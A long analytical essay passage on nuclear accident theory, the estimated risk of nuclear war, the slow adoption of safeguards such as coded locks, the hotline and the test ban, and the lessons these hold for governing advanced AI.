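The dispute over luck has a counterpart in research on power stations, aircraft carriers and other hazardous technology. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot see, as with the miswired alarm at Volk Field in 1962. The second is tight coupling, which means that one step follows another too fast for people to step in. A fifteen-minute missile warning leaves them very little time. Perrow called these "normal accidents" because they come from the design of the system and would happen sooner or later even with good staff.

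Other researchers, many of them at Berkeley, studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which have few serious accidents despite the danger of the work. In their high-reliability theory, the four main reasons are that leaders put safety first, important parts have backups, the people on the spot have the training and authority to act, and the organization learns from its mistakes.

The theories differ most on backups. High-reliability researchers expect a second device to catch the failures of the first, while Perrow expected backups to add complexity, hide faults and encourage people to take more risks.

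Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that should have favoured high-reliability theory, because few organizations had more money, stricter discipline or better reasons to avoid an accident. In the archives he found many more dangerous incidents than he had expected, and he concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. Safety measures sometimes created new hazards, as when the bomber monitoring the Thule radar crashed in 1968. Sagan also found that units played down their mistakes or blamed individuals, so the rest of the organization couldn't learn from them.

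Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, objected that Sagan had set up a straw man. La Porte's group had described how some organizations achieve very good safety records, but had not claimed that anyone could prevent every accident. Perrow's theory predicts that an accident will happen eventually but not how often, so decades without an accidental nuclear war cannot refute it. Supporters of each theory can cite the same incident as evidence, one side because a safeguard failed and the other because something else prevented a disaster.

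Planned safeguards worked more often than the word "luck" suggests, though several of the most alarming incidents in 1962 ended well for reasons nobody had planned. In 1979 and 1980, officers dismissed the false alarms by checking sensors whose data reached them directly, as the designers had intended. At Goldsboro, the last barrier was a switch that engineers had installed to prevent an accidental detonation. But at Volk Field, an officer had to improvise, stopping nuclear-armed fighters by flashing his car's headlights.

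Lewis and colleagues describe another kind of accident, which the sociologist John Downer calls "epistemic". It happens when engineers rely on a scientific assumption that was reasonable at the time but turns out to be wrong. The mistake about lithium-7 in the Castle Bravo test fits this description. Neither strict discipline nor more backups would have corrected it.

### What 80 years without nuclear war can prove

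Suppose the chance of nuclear war is the same every year and call it *p*. By the formula that the SIOP-62 planners used for weapons reaching a target, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Constant risk per year | Chance of war within 10 years | Chance of war within 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 8% |
| 1% | 10% | 55% |
| 3.7% | 31% | 95% |

A risk that looks small in any one year can therefore become large over a lifetime.

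The same formula shows how little we can infer from the absence of nuclear war since 1945. If the risk had been a constant 3.7 percent a year, the world would have had about a one-in-20 chance of getting through 80 years without a nuclear war. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the record therefore rules out only constant risks higher than that. Counting from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, raises the limit only to about 3.9 percent.

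The record does favour the lower risks slightly. Someone in 1945 might have thought that yearly risks of nuclear war of 0.1 percent and 1 percent were equally likely. The chance of reaching 2025 without a nuclear war was 92 percent at the lower risk and 45 percent at the higher one. After 80 years without one, that person should think the lower figure about twice as likely as the higher. Eighty years of evidence would therefore change their view only modestly, even though one risk is ten times the other.

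Assuming a constant risk is also unrealistic. The danger was surely greater in October 1962 than in October 1992, and it depends on who is in power, how many weapons are on alert and whether the governments are talking to each other. Suppose the Cuban crisis carried a 20 percent chance of nuclear war and each of the other 79 years carried 0.1 percent. The total risk over 80 years would be 26 percent, and more than three-quarters of it would come from less than two weeks. The average would be about 0.4 percent a year, but no single year would have carried that risk. A past average is also a poor guide to a future with more nuclear-armed countries and different weapons.

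Known close calls can add to this evidence only if someone can estimate how likely each was to end in war. If each of the 13 Chatham House cases had an independent 1 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance that at least one would have done so is 12 percent. At 10 percent each, it is 75 percent. Finding a fourteenth case would barely change either total, but a better estimate of the danger in a typical case could change it a lot. This is why the argument over Able Archer matters, and why we can learn little about the odds from the number of close calls alone.

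### Published estimates

Engineers use a method called probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened. For a nuclear power station, they list the chains of smaller failures that could lead to a disaster and multiply the probabilities along each chain. Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, finds it surprising that nobody has seriously considered this method in forming American nuclear strategy.

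In 2008 Hellman applied the method to one route to war, a crisis like the one over Cuba. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 6 percent a year. One of the three did, so he put the chance of a major crisis at about 2 percent a year. He then guessed that such a crisis has a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading someone to use a nuclear weapon, and that this use has a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying these numbers gives a 0.02 to 0.5 percent chance of full-scale war by this route each year. The top of the range is 25 times the bottom, entirely because of the two guesses. Hellman acknowledges that crises fit the method badly, because a crisis can have any degree of severity, while a part such as a cooling pump usually either works or fails.

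| Who made the estimate | Estimate | What it covers | Equivalent over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 33–50% | Any war with the Soviet Union in October 1962 | – |
| Bundy | Up to about 1% | Nuclear war in October 1962 | – |
| Hellman | 0.02–0.5% a year | Full-scale nuclear war after a crisis like Cuba | 2–33% |
| Nate Silver, statistician | About 0.35% a year | Large-scale nuclear war | 24% |

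Kennedy's range is at least 33 times Bundy's figure, partly because Kennedy included conventional war. Hellman's range covers only one route to nuclear war, so the total risk on his assumptions would be higher.

Other researchers have studied the risk of nuclear war without estimating its probability. In 2018 Seth Baum and colleagues built a model with 14 ways a nuclear war could start, some deliberate and others through false alarms or escalation. They also collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to one, but left calculating a total probability for later work. In 2023 the US National Academies published a report for Congress on the strengths and weaknesses of methods for assessing the risk of nuclear war, but did not estimate the risk itself. Scouras, who works on nuclear risk at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, argues that historical cases, expert opinion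 and engineering models each give only part of the answer and that analysts must combine them.

Combining methods will not help much if they all depend on the same doubtful evidence. Experts form their opinions partly from the historical cases, and modellers ask experts for the numbers they cannot measure. The published estimates support a risk between a few hundredths of a percent and a few percent a year. Even the low end is much higher than the one-in-a-million yearly limit that the Pentagon adopted for an accidental explosion anywhere in its arsenal.

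### Missing and exaggerated cases

Researchers disagree on how many cases to count. Bennett, writing for the same laboratory as Scouras, lists 12 cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or may have considered using them, and another 13 in which a weapon might have exploded by accident or without permission. He treats the known close calls as a minimum, partly because the people involved have reasons to hide such events.

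China shows how much may be missing from the record of close calls. Lewis and colleagues know of no case of near use there. But during a border crisis with the Soviet Union in 1969, Mao Zedong's deputy, Lin Biao, put the armed forces on alert, including the country's small nuclear force. The official Chinese account says that Lin acted without authority. Many historians doubt this, but they have few documents to check it against.

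Memory can distort the record in the other direction. A spy seems more important if his warning prevented a war, and stories about nearly going to war tend to grow more dramatic with retelling. Torigian's review of Miles's article (*Article Review 1024*, 2021) begins with a list of famous Cold War scenes that probably never happened, including Khrushchev banging his shoe on a table at the United Nations. The accounts of Brzezinski's early-morning telephone call and of the argument aboard B-59 also became more dramatic as people retold them.

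But participants may also play down the danger. Soviet generals who denied any fear in 1983 had professional pride to protect. Archives can be biased too. The historian Vojtech Mastny points out that East German intelligence officers shredded many files in late 1989 but kept those that made their agents look competent or like peacemakers. Miles relies partly on the surviving files, so the calm he found in them may be somewhat exaggerated.

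A stranger problem is that nobody would be left to study the worst outcomes. Suppose 1,000 imaginary worlds each have a 5 percent chance every year of a war that kills everyone, and another 1,000 have no such risk. After 80 years, people survive in only about 17 of the dangerous worlds. Historians in all 1,017 surviving worlds see no such war in their past. Some philosophers conclude that these historians can learn nothing about their own risk from a peaceful past, since any historian alive to look would find one. Others reply that 1,000 of the 1,017 worlds with historians are safe, so a historian who sees a peaceful past should still think the risk is probably low.

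This puzzle matters less for nuclear war than for a disaster that would leave no survivors. Most of the nuclear wars that could have started since 1945 would have left many people alive, and some of them would have written about it. The absence of nuclear war is therefore evidence about the odds, though it is weaker evidence about the largest wars, which would have left the fewest people to write about them.

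### When a near miss looks like proof of safety

People can recognise a near miss and still learn the wrong lesson from it. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making, tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants read about the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same questionable choices in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants judged the manager by the outcome, even when it was due to luck. They rated the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one and more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

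In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely dust storm or stop and wait. All saw the same odds of storm damage to the rover. Those who also learned that earlier missions had come through such storms unharmed were more willing to drive. Dillon and Tinsley think that near misses make a given probability feel less dangerous, even if people don't revise the probability.

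Past successes can justify a risk if there are enough of them and conditions have not changed, but it is a mistake to treat a few lucky escapes as a long safety record. Pentagon officials came close to this mistake in the 1970s, when they kept weapons with known faults in service partly because no accident had yet caused a nuclear explosion. Lewis and colleagues make the same point about nuclear organizations in general, where people forget near misses, treating them as "non-events".

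The effect depends on how people hear about the escape. In later experiments on hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became less cautious after a storm that had left their house unharmed. They became more cautious if the description drew attention to how easily the storm could have hurt someone. Sandia's engineers described the Goldsboro accident both ways, first as a success for the safety switch and later as a narrow escape.

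## How long safeguards took, and the case for preparing in advance

An organization that treats a narrow escape as a success has little reason to hurry with repairs. The safeguard lag (how long a hazard existed before there was a working safeguard against it) ranged from about 7 to 23 years for six hazards of the early nuclear age.

| Hazard | Appeared | First known written warning | First serious failure | Working safeguard | Lag |
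|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized use of American weapons held for allies | 1957 | 1958 | None known | Coded locks, 1964 (target date) | 7 years |
| Slow messages between leaders in a crisis | 1949 | 1958 | 1962, Cuban missile crisis | Hotline, 1963 | 14 years |
| Unauthorized launch of Minuteman missiles | 1962 | 1958 | None known | Codes kept outside the launch centre, 1977 | 15 years |
| Fallout from tests | 1945 | 1940 | 1954, Castle Bravo | Test ban, 1963 | 18 years |
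| Accidental detonation of sealed-pit weapons | 1957 | 1958 | 1961, Goldsboro | First bomb with strong and weak links, 1977 | 20 years |
| Spread of weapons to more countries | 1945 | 1944 | 1949, Soviet test | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 23 years |

Some of these dates are matters of judgement. The lag for slow messages is counted from when both countries had the bomb, and would be only about four years if counted from the first intercontinental missiles. "Working" also overstates how well some of the safeguards worked. The 1968 treaty, for example, needed a good deal of repair.

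In all four cases with a serious failure, someone had described the danger in writing 3 to 14 years earlier, so a lack of foresight does not explain the delays. The table cannot show how reliable such warnings are in general, because it omits warnings about dangers that never appeared.

### The coded lock

In October 1958 Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, finished *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé 1958), a study of how a nuclear weapon might go off by accident or without permission. It proposed putting locks on the weapons and adding more sensors to keep them from firing in the wrong conditions. Iklé recalled, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, that one airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon alone, and that he had also recommended always having two people at critical controls. General Power was citing SAC's "Two-Man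 Policy" as a reason for confidence by February 1959, according to the National Security Archive, but the locks took longer.

The push for these safeguards grew out of concern about American warheads in Europe. In December 1957 NATO had decided to stock the warheads for its members' forces, although American law required the United States to keep custody. Late in 1960 a group from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, toured the bases. The group's chairman, Chet Holifield, later told a closed hearing that the Americans had "just a token custody", according to the record published by the National Security Archive. His group worried about sabotage or a "Colonel's Revolt" in a country with an unstable government. One base relied on ordinary telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

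Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos, went along as an adviser. In a well-known story from the trip, he asked an American sentry what he would do if a pilot tried to take off with a bomb without permission. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb.

Agnew already knew of a better solution. Stevens describes a switch that Don Wilkes, an engineer at Sandia, had invented for demolition charges, which soldiers carry into place by hand. The sensors that kept a missile warhead safe until it was in flight were no use for these charges, so Wilkes's switch responded to a series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. Two of his colleagues had shown it to Agnew at a routine briefing in 1960. After the trip, Agnew realized that if only Americans knew the right pulses, an ally could hold a bomb without being able to use it.

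The device became known as the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents a weapon from being armed without a code held elsewhere. In an early version, each of two custodians knew half of a four-digit code, and the switch took between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes to open.

The armed services disliked the device, which Sandia had called a "prescribed" action link, and insisted on "permissive" instead. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Three secret studies examined the question in 1961 and early 1962, and some of them concluded that guards and fences were enough. Meanwhile, Kennedy and Bundy had stopped sending weapons to allies until there were plans to fit locks, according to the National Security Archive.

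In May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave him five options for putting locks on nuclear weapons in NATO. The smallest covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert, and would cost $2.9 million. The largest covered all nuclear weapons committed to NATO, including those of American forces. It would take until August 1964 and cost $23.4 million, less than 0.05 percent of a year's American defence spending. Wiesner thought the locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis. They could not fully protect a weapon that an organized group had seized. On 6 June Kennedy chose the largest option in a White House order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962).

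The restriction the locks imposed was also reversible. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. If war seemed close, a president could give the code to the custodians in the field, and the weapons would be as ready as before.

The congressmen who had started this effort thought Kennedy had gone too far. Holifield saw no need for locks on weapons aboard American ships or on others wholly in American hands. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs and soon to take over NATO's forces, reasonably feared that an explosion at a headquarters would leave troops with weapons they could not use.

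Congress provided the money anyway. The first kits reached Air Force missile units within about seven months, which Stevens considers remarkable. The batteries and chargers then had problems, and Sandia had to send engineers to Europe to fix them and calm very resentful officers. In March 1963 the government gave the programme the highest national priority (National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963).

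### Eight zeros

Kennedy's order did not cover missiles in the United States. In August 1963 the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, until a feasibility report was ready. McNamara believed he then made sure the missiles got them.

Bruce Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, told McNamara otherwise four decades later. According to Blair's *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), SAC had installed the locks but set them all to 00000000 so that they could not delay a launch. Crews followed a checklist that required them to make sure nobody had dialled in any other number. McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

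When Congress asked about the story, the Pentagon denied it, replying that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman (quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014). Blair (2015) disputed this by citing the Air Force's own manuals. In the 1973 version, crews were to keep the eight code switches at zero "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. SAC's official history for 1977 describes a new panel and the removal of the "launch enable code" from the launch centre. After that, the crew would receive the code only with a launch order.

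The SAC history is the strongest evidence, because it shows that before 1977 the launch crews had the code, so the lock could not stop them whatever the digits were. The evidence for eight zeros is also good, since the manual, the checklist and Blair's memory match.

Dialling zeros was not enough to fire a missile, because two officers also had to turn keys several metres apart within a few seconds of each other. However, *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025) relates that launch officers worked out how one person could turn both keys with a spoon and a piece of string. Bellovin, a computer scientist who studies these locks, had earlier pointed out that Blair was describing a control on the missile, while a PAL sits inside the weapon. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) explains that PALs were originally meant to protect weapons from allies and invaders, not from American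 launch crews.

Bellovin credits the 1977 change to Blair, who had pressed the Air Force and Congress about the danger of terrorists taking over a launch centre. But according to the SAC history that Blair quotes, SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, which meant letting one officer sleep on duty. That broke the two-person rule, so SAC needed a technical barrier to replace it. Both explanations may be true, but the second suggests that SAC accepted the safeguard once it helped save money.

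Sandia had a similar disappointment with the B61-5, the first bomb with the new strong and weak links. The F-4 fighters that carried it for NATO were too old to have equipment for sending the unlocking signal in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send the signal as late as possible, but the Air Force chose a bypass switch on the bomb's case, so bombs on peacetime alert had one of their two main safety features turned off.

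### The hotline and the test ban

People had proposed a direct link between Washington and Moscow years before the Cuban crisis. The strategist Thomas Schelling suggested one in 1958, according to Electrospaces (2012). In March 1960 Jess Gorkin, editor of the magazine *Parade*, published an open letter urging Eisenhower and Khrushchev to set up a telephone line to prevent accidental war, as This Day in Quotes recounts. A presidential task force recommended a link in 1961, but Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60* reports that neither the military nor the State Department approved. In early 1962 both governments included fast communications in their draft treaties on general disarmament, according to the German foundation KAS, but those treaties had no chance of being adopted, and the link was held up with them.

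The crisis, in which a letter could take half a day to arrive, ended the resistance. The United States proposed a link on its own on 12 December 1962, according to Miller's (2024) history of hotlines. The two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, and the line opened on 30 August. It carried typed messages, which gave each side time to translate and think. Neither country had to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

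The test ban took much longer to follow the disaster that prompted it. Within weeks of Castle Bravo in March 1954, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Serious talks began in 1958, and the nuclear powers stopped testing while they negotiated. Underground tests were the difficulty, because instruments abroad could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow regarded as spying. Much the same dispute had helped defeat the Baruch Plan. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the next month it exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever.

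In July 1963 the American, British and Soviet governments agreed to leave underground tests out of a test ban treaty, and they finished it in under two weeks. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which other countries could detect from a distance. The treaty ended most of the fallout, though France and China tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. It hardly slowed weapons development, since the United States carried out more than half of all its nuclear tests underground after 1963.

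### The treaty against the spread of weapons

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might be able to make nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, traces this forecast to a secret study by McNamara. The study named eight countries that might have weapons by 1973, but only China and Israel did. Most forecasters at the time assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so.

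Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a vague promise of disarmament. France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all stayed out of the early treaty, which Robichaud compares to "a white picket fence".

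After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries agreed on a list of equipment they would sell only under safeguards. By 1975, membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had risen from 46 countries to 91, but inspectors were still mostly limited to checking what each government declared. After Iraq's secret weapons programme was discovered in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up stricter rules, which about 140 countries have accepted. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The treaty deserves only part of the credit for keeping that number low, because American and Soviet protection also gave many allies less reason to want a bomb.

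### What made a safeguard fast

The hotline and the NATO locks progressed quickly once a president had decided on them, and most of the technical work for both was already done. They also burdened the armed services very little. The Minuteman code seemed likely to reduce SAC's readiness, and SAC avoided it for about fifteen years.

Having someone in charge helped. Kennedy's order on the NATO locks made the AEC and the defense secretary responsible for money, a schedule and further research, and a congressional committee was watching. McNamara apparently assumed that the Minuteman locks were working because they had been installed, and nobody outside SAC seems to have checked.

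Shocking events mattered less than people often suppose. The NATO locks came after a few congressmen visited some bases, without any known theft or misuse. Castle Bravo shocked the world, but the test ban came nine years later. Shocks worked best when they removed the last objection to something cheap and ready, such as the hotline or, after the false alarm of November 1979, NORAD's test computer. Six cases are too few to rank these causes with confidence, especially because low cost and technical readiness often went together.

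### The argument for preparing early

These histories support a general argument for building institutions before a powerful technology is in wide use. The argument is that people can foresee some of the technology's hazards, but institutions to deal with them take years to build, and early choices become hard to reverse. Waiting for the first serious failure would then be a mistake, because that failure may do too much harm to be useful as a lesson.

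The nuclear record suggests that experts foresaw the kinds of danger from nuclear weapons better than their size or timing. Five years before there was a bomb, Frisch and Peierls expected wind to carry radioactive material to civilians. Yet experts overlooked how much lithium-7 would add to the yield of the Bravo test and, for decades, how smoke from a nuclear war would affect the climate. Early forecasts underestimated how fast nuclear weapons would spread, and later ones greatly overestimated it.

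Institutions take years to set up, mainly because people have to agree on them. Sandia, by contrast, could deliver locks for nuclear weapons in months. Preparation cannot produce agreement, but it can shorten the work that remains when agreement becomes possible. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months, because the IAEA already had the experts, lawyers and members. Creating such a body during the emergency would have taken far longer.

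Some early choices were hard to reverse because equipment and plans depended on each other. The F-4's old wiring defeated a safety feature that Sandia had spent years developing, and war plans built around fully assembled weapons kept faulty bombs on alert in the 1970s. A daily practice that one commander could stop was easier to change. SAC ended its airborne alert the day after the Thule crash.

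Whether a first failure would have been intolerable depends on the hazard. The Bravo test did lasting harm to the people under its fallout, but governments could still learn from it. An accidental hydrogen bomb explosion near an American city, or a launch on a false warning, might have left them much less chance to learn. Since neither happened, the record doesn't show how governments would have responded.

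Suppose a hazard has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster until a safeguard is in place. With a lag of 16 years, close to the average in the table, the chance of a disaster before the safeguard arrives is about 15 percent. If preparation cuts the lag to eight years, the chance falls to about 8 percent, a reduction of roughly 7 percentage points. If only one in five such warnings is about a real hazard, the average reduction is about 1.4 points. That would still justify spending $23.4 million on locks, but perhaps not banning a whole field of research.

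### Three objections

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, changing it has become slow and expensive. If he was right, people who prepare early are mostly guessing at what will need to change.

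Collingridge himself advised favouring decisions that people can monitor and reverse. Some nuclear preparation fits this advice. Wiesner told Kennedy to build a lock into the electronics of every future weapon, "so that the option of a permissive link would always exist". A president could decide later how to use it. Collingridge's dilemma is a stronger objection to detailed rules than to research and options like this lock.

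Early safeguards can also aim at the wrong danger. The congressmen who visited Europe worried about allies, and Holifield thought locks on American-held weapons unnecessary. About a month after he said so, the frightening moments of the Cuban crisis involved American pilots and Soviet submariners carrying their own countries' weapons. American missile submarines had no comparable coded control until the 1990s. Preparation can even make things worse. Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme to share civilian nuclear technology, helped spread the ability to make bomb material. India took the plutonium for its 1974 test from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

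This is a good reason to prepare for several dangers at once, and to let outsiders question which ones matter. Wiesner had listed misuse by American troops among the problems a lock might address. Kennedy's order was broader and better than what the committee had wanted, although it covered only NATO's weapons.

The strongest objection to preparing in advance is that fixing safeguards after they fail has often worked. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began weak and grew stronger after each failure, and Robichaud concludes that people should not despair if the first rules for a new technology look feeble. On this view, governments can start late and improve the rules as they go.

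But the failures that improved the treaty were survivable. India's test killed nobody, and Iraq never completed a bomb. Governments also had a treaty and an inspectorate to repair because earlier negotiators had built them despite incomplete evidence. Faults also have to be noticed before they can be repaired, and McNamara did not learn about the Minuteman codes until more than 35 years after he left office. The record therefore supports starting early with modest measures and expecting to fix them, and gives little support to waiting where a single failure could be catastrophic.

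### Asilomar

Biologists acted unusually early on the risks of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium related to one that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds of work.

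About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Low-risk work could be done in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. The group thought some experiments were too dangerous to do at all. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these principles into binding rules for its grants. This was only about four years after Berg's laboratory first joined DNA from different sources, and there had been no known accident.

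The danger turned out to be much smaller than people had feared, so Asilomar does not prove that early rules prevent disasters. It does answer part of Collingridge's worry, because the biologists set rules while deeply uncertain about the danger, and the agency began relaxing them within a few years as scientists learned more. The rules delayed research only modestly.

Researchers in genetic engineering faced much easier conditions than nuclear physicists had. They were few and mostly knew each other, they published openly, and one agency controlled much of the money. None of them believed that pausing for a few months would let a wartime enemy win. The organizers kept biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union was then secretly starting to use genetic engineering to develop them. Asilomar's rules helped researchers who wanted to be careful agree on how, but did nothing to restrain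 a government that wanted the technology because it was dangerous. Governments of that kind had been the main difficulty with nuclear weapons since 1945.

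## What carries over to artificial intelligence

As with genetic engineering, most of the leading researchers in artificial intelligence work outside the military. But rival governments also want AI for the advantage it could give them in war, as they did the bomb. Proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe borrow heavily from nuclear institutions. In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI systems. Others have called for an AI Manhattan Project.

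### What researchers borrow from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case and sorts them into four areas.

| Area | What the works draw on | A common doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | Secrecy, scientists' warnings and the first attempts at control | There is only one history to learn from |
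| International security | Deterrence, and limits on who gets key materials | AI is not a single kind of weapon |
| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and arms control | Inspectors can't count software as they count uranium |
| Safety rules within a country | Licensing, liability and incident reporting in nuclear power | Companies control the systems, which even experts find hard to interpret |

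Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that borrows directly from nuclear deterrence. Under their scheme, no country would try to dominate the others with superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities), because its rivals could sabotage its AI facilities. Stafford and colleagues borrowed more loosely, building a mathematical model that combines an arms race with a race for patents. In this model, investing in safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

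Hatz argues that AI and nuclear weapons don't have to be closely similar for the comparison to be useful, in response to the common objection that they are too different for such lessons. Nuclear strategy gives people a vocabulary for describing a rivalry, including how it differs from the Cold War. Failures such as the Baruch Plan are warnings. And because governments once seriously discussed giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work, people can propose something equally bold for AI without sounding absurd.

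The last of these uses requires very little similarity between nuclear weapons and AI, but warnings require more than Hatz acknowledges. The Baruch Plan is a warning for AI only if it failed for reasons that still apply. If it failed because Stalin would not have accepted any inspectors, we can learn little from it about negotiating with a different government. Hatz also counts it as a lesson when a successful nuclear policy turns out not to suit AI, but that mostly teaches us about AI. Her selection of works probably also favours the comparison, because she left out those that discuss it without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth.

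### Where the comparison breaks down

In February 2026 more than 60 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and national security met to discuss the comparison. They found it "informative and incomplete", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

Private companies build the most advanced AI, mainly to sell it, whereas the government built and owned every American atomic bomb. Truman could therefore keep the bombs out of military hands by leaving them with the Atomic Energy Commission. Several participants thought that talk of a Manhattan Project for AI obscures this difference, because the government can't rely on secrecy or direct control to manage systems it doesn't build.

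AI is also much easier to copy. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who steals the file has the finished product. Running a large model still takes many specialized chips, so some researchers want to control chips as the nuclear treaties control uranium and plutonium. But chips are not radioactive, so a hidden stock is harder to detect. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar who wrote a background paper for the meeting, adds that the IAEA can say roughly how much plutonium or enriched uranium is enough to worry about. Nobody can set such a clear limit for computing power, because a model's abilities also depend on its data, design and training.

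Governments could keep nuclear weapons to themselves without depriving their citizens of anything they used. AI has a huge number of ordinary uses, and the same model may help a hospital, a bank and an army, so strict limits on AI would deprive people of far more.

People also disagree about what an AI catastrophe would look like, or whether one is likely. After August 1945, nobody doubted that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. Panda thinks AI may never have its "Hiroshima moment", and that its effects may build up gradually, as those of electricity did. This contrast is slightly overstated, because Hiroshima did not show what a nuclear war would do. War planners continued to leave fire out of their estimates, and scientists did not study the effect of smoke on the climate until the 1980s.

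These differences matter most for lessons that depend on the physics of the bomb, such as how to track its materials, and less for lessons about organizational failures. In 1979 NORAD's test data got into a live warning system, and for years nobody outside SAC checked whether the Minuteman locks worked. A company that runs AI systems could make either mistake. Panda similarly attributes the Cuban missile crisis largely to misperception, poor communication and bad incentives.

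Armed forces already use AI in parts of their nuclear command systems. At the February meeting, participants worried that faster analysis would leave leaders less time to talk, doubt and correct mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that AI should never have authority to launch a weapon. It also suggests tests for false alarms that include the officers as well as the software, and a new review before anyone moves a tool from one use to another, such as from maintenance to warning. The alarms of June 1980 support including officers in the tests, since SAC's officers took a number on a display seriously after the sensors had shown nothing.

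### The missile crisis in 31 hours

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. They estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Once the two totals are similar, AI's growth would drive the growth of research as a whole.

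To show what this might feel like, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The United States drops the first atomic bomb three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and Arkhipov has less than an hour to calm his captain. On the same scale, President Kennedy's six days of private deliberation shrink to about 14 hours. Robert Kennedy thought even a 24-hour limit would have led to a much riskier choice.

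MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people and institutions would not keep up if events sped up tenfold. They compare this to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If people also thought and talked ten times as fast, history would come out the same.

The coded locks on NATO's weapons show how a safeguard could lag behind technology if AI sped up technical work but not officials' decisions. NATO decided to stock American warheads for its members in December 1957. Kennedy ordered the locks four and a half years later, and the schedule then allowed 26 months to fit them all. If AI had made the technical work ten times faster, but officials had taken just as long to notice the problem and agree on a solution, fitting the locks would have taken under three months and the whole process would still have taken about four years and nine months. If technology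 in general had also moved ten times as fast, it would have advanced about 47 years in that time, so locks designed for the weapons of the late 1950s would have been ready when technology had reached the level of about 2005.

This calculation assumes that the danger grows with technology and not just with time. It also assumes that factories and repair crews speed up as much as designers do, which is generous, and that nothing can hurry an agreement, which may be too pessimistic. The two governments agreed on the hotline within eight months of the Cuban crisis, and AI advisers might help officials understand a problem sooner.

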